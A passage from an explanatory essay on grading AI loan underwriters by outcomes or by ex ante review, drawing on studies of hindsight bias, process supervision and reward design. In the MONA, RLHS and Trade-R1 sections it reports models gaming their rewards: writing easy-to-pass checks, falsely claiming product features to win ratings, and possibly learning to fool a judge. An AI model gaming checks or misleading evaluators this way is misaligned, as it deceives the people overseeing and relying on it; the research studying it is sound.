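0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%,

and a model that matches it will approve the loans. A model that correctly answers 4% gets a worse score on every loan, in every kind of year. Outcomes would reveal the traders' error over enough years, but a reward based only on their prices never would. Similarly, a target built from many analysts' forecasts before the housing crash would have taught a model to underestimate the risk of falling prices.

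Even so, a biased price can be better than a short record. The traders' estimate is 1.5 percentage points too low, but the lax book's default rate has a standard deviation of 4 points from year to year. The lender would need about eight independent years of loans before the average default rate was typically closer to the true rate than the price. To check whether the price is that accurate, the lender needs either default records that span several recessions or a close look at the evidence the traders used.

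## Grading a judgment on what was known at the time

A lender can compare a forecast with a market price or a past default rate, but neither shows how the underwriter reached the forecast. An *ex ante grader*, a person or model that scores a judgment using only the information available when it was made, also checks the underwriter's reasoning. If the grader works, a careless approval gets a low grade even in a calm year, when the loan will probably make money, and a careful approval keeps its high grade in a recession.

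### Grading one loan

Suppose an AI underwriter approves a typical applicant from the lax book and reports a 2% probability of default. The lender can grade this approval as follows:

1. On the day of the decision, save everything the underwriter had, including the application, the documents it retrieved, any economic forecasts and its written reasoning. Add information that it could easily have obtained but did not, such as a credit report it never requested.
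2. Pick the cases to grade at random. If the lender sends only troubled loans for review, the grader can guess the outcome from the request.
3. Ask the grader for its own default probability before showing it the underwriter's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence the estimate.
4. Have the grader check the underwriter's work against the file, using a fixed list of questions called a *rubric*.
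5. Store the grade with a timestamp before anyone knows the outcome.

| Question in the rubric | Finding for this loan |
|---|---|
| Did the underwriter gather the evidence it needed? | Yes, it verified the applicant's income and other debts |
| Does its conclusion follow from the evidence? | No, it treated the default rate of recent calm years as the long-run rate |
| How close is its probability to the grader's? | It reported 2%, and the grader estimates 4% |
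| Did it consider a recession? | No, and the grader estimates a 12% default probability in one |
| Is the decision worthwhile at the grader's probability? | No, it loses $0.56 per $100 lent on average |

The grader's 4% is the lax book's average over the cycle, so the reward for approving is −$0.56 whether or not a recession follows.

The lender also has to decide how much each question counts. If it just added up points, this underwriter could earn credit for gathering evidence while approving loans that lose money, so expected profit should count most. The other checks still matter because an underwriter that guesses the right probability without evidence will probably be wrong about the next applicant.

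Some exposure is visible only across the whole loan book. The concentrated lender's hotel loans, for example, were each sound but could fail together. A grader that reads one application at a time would miss this, so the file should include the loans the lender already holds.

The grade also needs to come soon after the decision. A one-year loan approved in January is still unresolved in September, but by then the grader may know that a recession has begun.

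### Process supervision and approval

AI developers already reward models for good intermediate steps, a method called *process supervision*. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) compared a model that scores every step of a mathematical solution with one that learned only from final answers. When each chose from many candidate solutions, the step-by-step scorer picked one with the right answer for about 78% of the test problems, and the other did so for about 72%. Trade-R1, a method for training trading models, similarly checks whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agree.

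A grader can mark a step in a proof or a statement about an applicant's income as right or wrong. For an estimate such as a 20% chance of recession, the grader has to judge whether the evidence supported it. Developers sometimes avoid such judgments by scoring a step on how often it leads to a correct final answer. In lending, the shared shock would then affect the grades again, because every step in a recession year's approvals would score lower.

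Chai and colleagues found that forecasting agents were right about as often with reasoning errors as without them. Outcomes may be too noisy to expose bad reasoning, which is a reason to grade the reasoning directly. But many of the errors graders flag may also make little difference to the forecast, which would weaken the case for grading reasoning.

*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, applies a related idea to tasks with several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be. In one test, a model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write checks that were easy to pass, because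 this raised its later reward, and MONA prevented this behavior.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to stop models from gaming their rewards over several steps, but it would also keep a recession from affecting the underwriter's training signal. The overseer would grade each loan decision on the day it was made, and the next year's defaults would not change the grade. Outcomes could still improve the overseer, since a lender can use decades of records to teach it about recessions without rewarding or punishing individual loan approvals for one year's defaults.

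The drawback is that the model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. If an underwriter discovers that an unusual group of applicants is very safe, a grader who shares the conventional view would mark it down for approving them, even though outcome rewards would eventually confirm the discovery.

### A precedent in company law

Courts have long had to judge decisions without treating bad results as proof of bad judgment. Under the *business judgment rule* in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Shareholders who sue over a loss must rebut that presumption with evidence beyond the loss itself.

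Two cases show how the rule works. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for almost 50% more than its market price. The Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent, because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after a short oral presentation, with no written analysis of the company's value. In the 2009 Citigroup case, shareholders argued that the bank's directors should have recognized the danger of its subprime investments, which had lost billions. The Court of Chancery dismissed those claims because large losses did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

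The rule is less useful for comparing AI underwriters because it protects any decision that meets a low standard. Two underwriters that gathered evidence and followed their instructions would both pass, even if one estimated risk much better. The rule also encourages paperwork. After the Trans Union case, boards routinely paid investment banks for opinions that a price was fair, and critics doubt that this improved the boards' decisions. An underwriter trained against a rubric could similarly learn to produce files that look thorough.

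### Why the outcome must be hidden

Judges and juries usually know that the decision they are reviewing ended badly, because the harm led to the lawsuit. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgments. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three quarters of the first group thought the precaution unnecessary, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. This tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened is called *hindsight bias*. An attempt to counteract it made no significant difference.

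People also show *outcome bias*, rating a decision by its result even when they have all the information the decision maker had. Baron and Hershey (1988) found this in five studies of medical decisions and monetary gambles. The participants they asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it did.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of these experiments as part of a survey of 2,058 Americans. Participants rated a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, on a scale from −3 to 3. In one version, the operation had an 8% risk of death and succeeded. In the other, the risk was 2%, but the patient died. The average rating was 1.66 after the success and 0.88 after the death, and a repeat about four weeks later gave similar results.

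Given what the doctor knew, the ratings should have been in the opposite order. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70. If that figure applies to patients who survive surgery, he could expect 13.8 more years at the 8% risk, 14.7 at the 2% risk and 10 without the operation. So participants gave the better decision the lower rating, and the gap of 0.78 points probably understates the effect of the outcome.

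### Hindsight in language models

The same survey also tested GPT-4.1-mini by having it simulate each participant. It rated the operation favourably in both versions, with no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the model was free of outcome bias, because ratings near the top of the scale leave little room for a difference. However, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a study by Almeida and others (2024) in which hindsight changed language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it changed people's.

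Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models can ignore an outcome when asked, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. Models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened. In separate conversations, they learned the outcome and estimated what the probability had been beforehand. Some of these prompts told the model to set the outcome aside. The table shows how far the estimates moved towards the outcome, in percentage points.

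| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, no model moved noticeably towards the outcome, and most moved slightly away from it. Without the instruction, three models moved almost 50 points towards the outcome. They may have taken the question to mean how likely the event was given that it had happened, which is not quite hindsight bias. If a grader did the same, the outcome would still determine the grade.

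These results do not show that an instruction is enough. The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and the models estimated probabilities instead of grading decisions. Among these results, Jhang had planned to treat only the instruction's effects on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and on Gemini at high effort as confirmatory, and both effects were small. Even a small overcorrection could matter in lending, where the difference between 2% and 4% separates a good borrower from a bad one. Hiding the outcome avoids both kinds of error.

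Removing the outcome from the file does not help if the grader learned it in training. The data used to train a model in 2026 includes the pandemic that followed a loan approved in January 2020. Deleting names and dates makes the period harder to recognize, but interest rates or a reference to a recent event could still reveal it. Jhang cites work by Zehan Li and others (2026) on the limits of instructing models to disregard their knowledge of past events. To grade old decisions, a lender can use a model whose training ended before the decision date, though older models may be weaker graders. For new decisions, the lender can avoid the problem by grading each one on the day it is made.

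The grader may also need protection from other people's verdicts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had models decide refund and insurance requests under written policies. Each request came with three near-copies and the decision recorded for each. Switching the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the facts unchanged, had the following effect on approvals:

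| Model | Fictional policies | Public policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +53.7 points | +41.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31.2 points | +32.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30.9 points | Not tested |

The effect is this large partly because Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek had found to be close calls. In a separate run, the effect fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request. The labels were also past decisions, not realized outcomes. But if a lender rejected most applicants in the last recession and the grader retrieves those rejections for comparison, they could lower the grades of sound approvals years later.

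### What agents learn from bad luck

Hindsight can also affect later decisions, because many AI agents write notes on their past work and read them before the next task. Nakayashiki tested this in 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with a rate of 50% to 70%. In the key condition, an agent had sensibly chosen the more reliable tool, but the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this episode. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the complete record of both tools, and chose which tool to use next.

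Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note instead. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake. The table shows the six models with the clearest effect and two attempts to reduce it. In the first, the instructions told the writer to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change.

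| Model | Original instructions | Judge only what was known | Same instructions for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

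Telling the writer to ignore luck, the most natural remedy, removed only about a third of the errors. The other remedy worked better on average, perhaps because the original instructions asked for recovery procedures after every failure, which implied that something had to change. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a failure could mean that the tool was currently broken, just as a wave of defaults could mean that a recession has begun. An underwriter should use such news when it assesses the next applicant, but that doesn't make its earlier approvals worse.

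Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool had worked by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant note. That may be because the record clearly favoured the other tool. A lender in a long calm period sees a string of repaid loans and has no such record to weigh against them.

### Persuasive answers

One objection to ex ante grading is that it rewards an underwriter for sounding right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models had to pick the better of two responses to a question. Rewriting the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased,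 but both kinds tended to err on the same prompts.

A lender can reduce this risk by having the underwriter fill in a fixed form and by checking each claim against the original documents. These measures help less when an answer is misleading but calm and well organized.

*RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied how training can produce such answers. In one setting, a chatbot advises customers on what to buy, and evaluators rate the advice before the customer has used the product. Their ratings therefore depend on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. For example, falsely claiming that a television has some feature raises the rating. Training on this feedback improved the ratings, but it made the chatbots more misleading and left customers worse off.

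Liang and colleagues addressed this by simulating what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the feature is missing, and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. This reduced the misleading answers and left customers better off. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the method can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world.

The outcomes were simulated, so the result does not clearly favour rewarding real outcomes over ex ante grades. A lender could also simulate a separate year for each loan, with recessions as frequent as the evidence at approval suggested. Economic conditions would then vary from loan to loan, and their effects would average out. The simulation would still need the right probability of recession, and the underwriter should have no part in choosing it.

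### Shared blind spots

A grader may also make the same mistakes as the underwriter, especially if both come from the same base model. If both estimate the chance of a recession at below 9%, the grader will reward the lax book's approvals every time, and their agreement will look like evidence that the approvals were right.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. The formula for correlated loans applies to graders too. If the errors of ten graders have a correlation of 0.5, the graders are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. A lender gains more by adding a grader with different training data, or a person who worked through the last recession, than by running ten copies of one model.

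The lender can also test a grader by planting errors. It could take 100 old files, remove the recession estimate from some, insert a false income figure in others, and count how many of the errors the grader catches. This test doesn't use loan outcomes, so a recession can't distort the result, but it measures only how well the grader catches the kinds of error the lender thought to plant.

### Recognizing quality

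The most basic objection is that graders may be unable to tell good judgments from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by having models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for that model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance.

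A grader that is right 60% of the time could still be useful if its errors were independent. Over 100 comparisons of the same kind, it would favour the better option on balance about 97% of the time. But if its errors come from a consistent preference, such as for proposals that sound ambitious, more comparisons will repeat the mistake rather than average it out, just as a shared shock doesn't average out the way idiosyncratic noise does. We can't tell from a grader's accuracy alone which kind of error it makes.

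Lending should be easier to grade than research. The grader can check income and debts against documents and compare its default probabilities with decades of records. Few such records exist for research proposals, and even the experts' labels are opinions. But a loan to a company with a new kind of business is more like a research proposal. Few past loans are comparable, so the lender would have little basis for trusting the grader's estimate over the underwriter's.

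## When to rely on outcomes, on ex ante grades, or on both

A grader that misjudges one kind of loan repeats the mistake on every such loan. A record of outcomes gets more accurate with each new year, so given enough time it will always become more accurate than a biased grader. A lender needs to know how long that takes and what to do until then.

### The break-even point

Suppose a lender wants to know a loan book's long-run default probability. It can average the default rates of *T* independent years, or it can ask a grader. If the book contains many loans, the average has a variance of about *V*/*T*, where *V* is the variance of the yearly default rate. The grader has a systematic error *b*, so its squared error is *b*² however many loans it grades. Outcomes are more accurate once

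*T* > *V*/*b*².

In the one-factor model, the careful book's default rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, which makes *V* about 4.8. Outcomes become more accurate than a grader that is off by one point after 4.8/1², or about five, independent years. For the lax book, *V* is about 14, so outcomes take longer to become more accurate than the same grader. Both cases take more calendar years than independent years because bad years come in runs. The table assumes the year-to-year correlation in S&P's records, 0.49.

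| Grader's error | Careful book, independent years | Careful book, calendar years | Lax book, independent years | Lax book, calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 19 | 55 | 55 | 160 |
| 1 point | 5 | 13 | 14 | 39 |
| 2 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The rule assumes that the underwriter, its borrowers and the grader's error stay the same throughout. A developer may replace an AI underwriter several times in 13 years, and the record would then mix the results of different systems.

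The rule also compares accuracy, but the lender has to approve or reject the book, so the direction of a grader's error can matter more than its size. A grader that estimates the careful book's default rate at 3% will always reject it, because the break-even rate is 2.9%. A grader that estimates 1% is just as inaccurate but always correctly approves it. In the example with only calm and recession years, a lender that relies on outcomes would wrongly reject the careful book 26% of the time after five years, 12% after ten and 3% after twenty.

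### How peers shorten the wait

Peer results reduce *V* by showing how hard each year was. The lender can correct its own default rate as follows:

corrected rate = own rate − *k* × (peers' rate this year − peers' long-run rate).

*k* is the number of points the lender's rate moves when its peers' rate moves by one point. Suppose the careful underwriter's peers all have books like the lax underwriter's, so *k* is 0.5. The corrected rate is 6 − 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 2% in a recession and 1 − 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 2% in a calm year, so either year alone gives the correct rate.

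Real peers are less informative. If the two rates have a correlation of 0.9, the correction removes 81% of the variance, and outcomes become more informative than the one-point grader after about one independent year instead of five. With a correlation of 0.7, this takes about two and a half years. A poor choice of *k* can eliminate the benefit. With *k* = 1, the corrected rate in the example would be 3% in a calm year and −2% in a recession, so it would vary as much as the uncorrected rate.

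The correction also needs the peers' long-run rate, and an error in that rate doesn't shrink as the lender's own record grows. S&P's 44 years of data on B-rated companies hold about as much information as 15 independent years, so the average default rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With *k* = 0.5, half of that error, or 0.4 points, would carry over to the corrected rate.

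### Weighing the two together

The lender does not have to choose one signal. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives outcomes a weight of

*T*/(*T* + *V*/*b*²)

and the grade the rest. In effect, the grade counts as *V*/*b*² extra years of outcomes. The table applies this to the careful book and a grader that is off by one point, with typical errors in percentage points.

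| Independent years of outcomes | Weight on outcomes | Error of outcomes alone | Error of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 51% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the grader estimates a default rate of 1% and the actual rate in a bad first year is 6.2%, the weighted average is only 1.9%.

Choosing these weights requires a good estimate of the size of *b*. If a lender thinks its grader is off by half a point but the true error is a whole point, the lender would give ten years of outcomes a weight of only 34%, and the weighted average would be no better than outcomes alone. Combining the signals also helps less if the grader learned about defaults from the same calm years that make up the lender's record, because both estimates would then be too low.

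The weights should change as evidence accumulates. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion about online experiments, where a product change's long-term effect is slow and noisy to measure. Analysts therefore rely on proxies, which are quicker measures that tend to move with the long-term one. The quality of a proxy is its true correlation with the long-term effect, divided by

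√(1 + noise variance/variance of the true effects on the proxy).

In a small experiment, the noise term dominates, so a steady proxy is best even if it is only loosely related to the goal. As the experiment gets larger, the noise shrinks and a closely related proxy becomes better. For a lender, the number of years of data corresponds to sample size. But Tripuraneni and colleagues could estimate these quantities from 307 past experiments, and no lender has records of that many business cycles.

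### A trading model trained on both

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, used a mixed reward to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to pick Chinese shares from daily news. The outcome part, *r*, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs. The ex ante part, *s*, comes from another language model that acts as a judge. It gives scores between 0 and 1 for whether

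- the news supports the reasoning,
- the decision follows from the reasoning, and
- the news supports the decision.

The average of the three is *s*. One day's news is about 30,000 tokens long, so a search step first finds the passages about the chosen shares. Without that step, the trained model's return on Chinese shares fell from 37.8% to 26.5%.

They tried two ways of combining the parts. The additive reward is *r* + 2*s*. The gated reward is

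*r* × (0.5 + *s*) if *r* is positive, and *r* × (2 − *s*) otherwise.

Under the gated version, a 4% gain receives a reward of 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with the worst, while a 4% loss receives a penalty of 4 with perfect reasoning and 8 with the worst. Simply multiplying *r* by *s* would let the model reduce its penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. In tests of that version, *s* averaged 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones.

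All training used Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered both countries from July to October 2025. The table shows averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the US returns.

| Training | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
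| Additive reward | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Gated reward | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

The clearest result is that training on returns alone halved the reasoning score while raising the Chinese return by five points. An overseer who looked only at profit would have seen an improvement. Both mixed rewards prevented the drop in the reasoning score without lowering the return. However, the mixed rewards included that score, so its rise is weaker evidence of better reasoning than a gain on an independent check would be.

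The evidence that the gated reward generalizes better is weak. It beat training on returns alone by 2.7 points in the US, but with five runs each and results that varied this much, the difference could easily be chance. The untrained model did best there, so none of the training demonstrably helped outside China. More runs would not resolve this, because every run covered the same four months, in which the Chinese index rose 18% and the US index 10%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method over full market cycles. They also stopped training early and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

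The gated formula also changes the reward for taking risks. With perfect reasoning, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. A share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% against the index then earns an average reward of +2.5, although its expected excess return is zero. If a lender used the same formula, a well-documented loan would earn 2.25 when repaid and lose 50 on default, which raises the break-even default rate from 2.9% to 4.3%. The lax underwriter's well-documented approvals would then earn a positive reward on average. The additive reward avoids this problem if well-reasoned refusals earn the same bonus as well-reasoned approvals.

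Under either formula, an underwriter is still penalized for a well-reasoned loan that defaults in a recession, because the gate can shrink or enlarge a loss but never turn it into a gain. Removing the shared part of the result takes a separate step. *Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in another trading system. It estimates how each stock normally moves with the market before a news event, subtracts that movement and the effects of industry and investment style, and trains the model on the remaining return.

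### Loan officers paid by results

Banks have faced the same choice in paying their staff. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had 206 experienced loan officers from Indian banks review real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. Each session had six applications: four for loans that performed, one for a loan that did not, and one that the lender had declined. The researchers randomly varied the pay for each decision.

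| Scheme | Approved, loan performs | Approved, loan defaults | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees |
| Strong incentives | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 |

Across 14,369 decisions, officers with strong incentives were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than those on the baseline scheme. Their approved loans earned the lender $149 to $176 more each, about 3% of the median loan. The volume bonus raised approvals by about eight points. It also led officers to give applications better risk ratings, although the ratings did not affect their pay. A lender should therefore not let anyone who gains from approvals, human or AI, do the grading.

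Delaying payment weakened the effect of strong incentives. In some sessions, officers had to pay for each extra section of a file they wanted to read. Strong incentives led them to buy 1.2 more sections than under the baseline scheme when they were paid immediately, but 0.5 fewer when they received the same payment 90 days later.

The experiment shows that outcome rewards can make people look harder at the evidence, but it doesn't test what happens when a shock distorts the rewards. The lender had made all the loans in the first half of 2009, so every officer faced the same economy. The officers also showed no sign of learning over repeated sessions. Their pay changed how much effort they made, whereas an outcome reward changes an AI underwriter's estimates of risk, and a bad year distorts those estimates.

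Cole and colleagues used something close to an ex ante grade. They measured how risky a loan had looked at the start by averaging the ratings of more than 100 officers, because they considered a single loan's result a poor guide to that risk.

### Forecasters judged on process or accuracy

Psychologists distinguish *outcome accountability*, or answering for results, from *process accountability*, or answering for how a decision was reached. Chang and others (2017) compared the two in a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament. They told one group that only accuracy would count. They scored a second group on process, with half the marks for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating, and half for how useful other forecasters found their explanations. They scored a third group equally on process and accuracy.

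On a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the average forecast scored 0.28 in the accuracy group, 0.30 in the mixed group and 0.33 in the process group. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the season. Scoring explanations made them more convincing. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading the process group's explanations (10.6% of the time against 8.2%), but those changes improved accuracy no more than changes prompted by the accuracy group.

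This is good evidence that process scores can omit lessons available from outcomes. However, the setting was favourable, with more than 130 varied questions and regular feedback. The evidence also covers only one season, so some of what the accuracy group learned may have applied only to the events of those months.

The meta-analysis *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability did better in the three with simple ones. This fits the earlier finding in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) that the advantage of process accountability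 in simple tasks did not extend to complex ones.

The split in the meta-analysis is only suggestive. Results varied widely even within each group of tasks, and the meta-analysis's table lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for the tournament and for an unrelated computer simulation, which looks like a copying error. Complexity is also different from randomness. The dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

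### Conditions that favour each signal

| Condition | Rely more on outcomes when | Rely more on ex ante grades when |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | The record covers many | The record covers one or two |
| Foreseeability | Judges made forecasts of many separate shocks | The question is whether a judge should have foreseen one shock |
| Exposure | The judge chose it and the record covers good and bad years | The judge chose it but no bad year has come yet |
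| Delay | Results arrive while the same system is still in use | The developer will replace the system first |
| Hiding the outcome | The grader already knows what happened | The grader can finish before anyone knows |
| Optimization | Training has pushed hard against the grader | The grader only monitors, or training against it is light |

When a shock is foreseeable, evaluators should use both outcomes and ex ante grades. Suppose one underwriter puts the chance of a recession at 60% and another at 20%. If the recession comes, the first underwriter will have given it three times the probability that the second did. That is evidence in the first underwriter's favor, but it counts as only one observation, even if the recession affects 10,000 loans. The lender should record each underwriter's recession forecast separately and score it once a year. It also needs a grader to check whether the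 evidence at the time supported 60%.

A grader can price exposure that the judge chose, such as too many hotel loans, before a bad year arrives.

Delay weakens a reward's effect on a loan officer but not on an AI model. However, a developer that releases a new AI underwriter every six months will never have a full year of results from the current one. Results from an old version are more useful for checking the grader, which may have stayed the same.

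A grader that knows the outcome can make both the grade and the weighted average less reliable. If it lowers its grades because it knows that a recession followed, the lender counts the recession twice in the weighted average, once in the default rate and again in the grade.

Training can also increase the grader's error. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. An underwriter trained on a grader's scores will tend to find the loans that the grader overrates, much as chatbots learned to mislead evaluators who rated advice before seeing its results. If this raises the grader's error on the careful book from 0.5 to 2 points, the break-even point falls from 19 independent years to about one. The lender therefore can't use an error estimated before training to judge how far to trust the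 grader afterwards.

### Using outcomes to audit the grader

A lender can use outcomes to test the grader rather than to reward or punish individual approvals. It groups past loans from all underwriters by the default probability the grader gave them, then compares that probability with the share of loans in each group that defaulted.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a test of this kind for language model judges:

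1. Collect trusted labels for a small sample and use them to convert the judge's scores into predicted labels.
2. For each new system or period, collect another small sample of trusted labels.
3. Check whether the average difference between the labels and the predictions is zero.
4. If it isn't, recalibrate the judge or stop using its scores to estimate absolute quality.

On 4,961 prompts answered by five systems, trusted labels for 5% of the answers were enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. The test also flagged a deliberately unhelpful system that the judge had overrated. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals from the judge's scores missed the true value in all 50 trials. The trusted labels came from a stronger language model, GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one model can be used to check another with few labels, but not that either model's judgments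 match real outcomes.

A shared shock would make step 3 unreliable. After a recession, even a perfect grader would fail the test, just as the auditor with one year of loans rejected a correct default probability. Choosing the loans at random would not fix this. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a randomized audit can work without a correct model of the judge's errors, but the audit's estimate is unbiased only if the cases are independent draws, and loans from one year are not independent.

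The lender can get around this by testing different parts of the grade separately, because they need different amounts of data.

One year of outcomes is often enough to test whether the grades rank loans correctly by risk. If 1,000 loans given a 2% chance of default and 1,000 given a 4% chance default equally often in a median year, the grader probably cannot distinguish 2% risks from 4% risks.

If the grader also recorded a default probability for a particular kind of year, such as a recession, one such year tests it directly. If it estimated 6% for the lax book in a recession and 12% of the loans defaulted, the estimate was clearly wrong. Recessions differ in severity, so the grader should tie its estimate to something measurable, such as a particular rise in unemployment.

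Errors in the long-run level take the longest to detect. The lender would need about 38 independent years of outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point error on the careful book at the usual 95% confidence level. A peer correction that removes 81% of the variance would cut this to about seven years. In practice, the lender has to take the frequency of recessions from public records that go back further than its own.

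A grader may still be useless if its estimates are right only on average over the long run. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recalibrated language model judges against workers' ratings and almost eliminated their average error, but the best judge still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Similarly, a grader that gave careful and lax borrowers the same pooled estimate of 3% would be right on average but would not help the lender choose between them.

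The audit misses rejected applications because they never produce an outcome. If the grader wrongly rates a group of applicants as too risky, the underwriter will learn to decline them, and no default record will show the mistake. The lender can check for such mistakes by approving a small random share of these applications. If it approves 1,000 loans of $10,000 each and they resemble the lax book, the test would cost about $56,000 on average over the cycle, but about $470,000 in a recession. The lender should keep these loans out of the underwriter's own record, since the underwriter did not choose them.

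When an audit finds an error, the lender can correct the grader, have it regrade the saved files using only what they contained at the time, and retrain the underwriter on the new grades. Suppose the audit shows that the grader underestimated how often restaurants fail in recessions. Every past restaurant loan would get a lower grade, including those that borrowers repaid, while sound loans to other businesses would keep their grades even if they defaulted.
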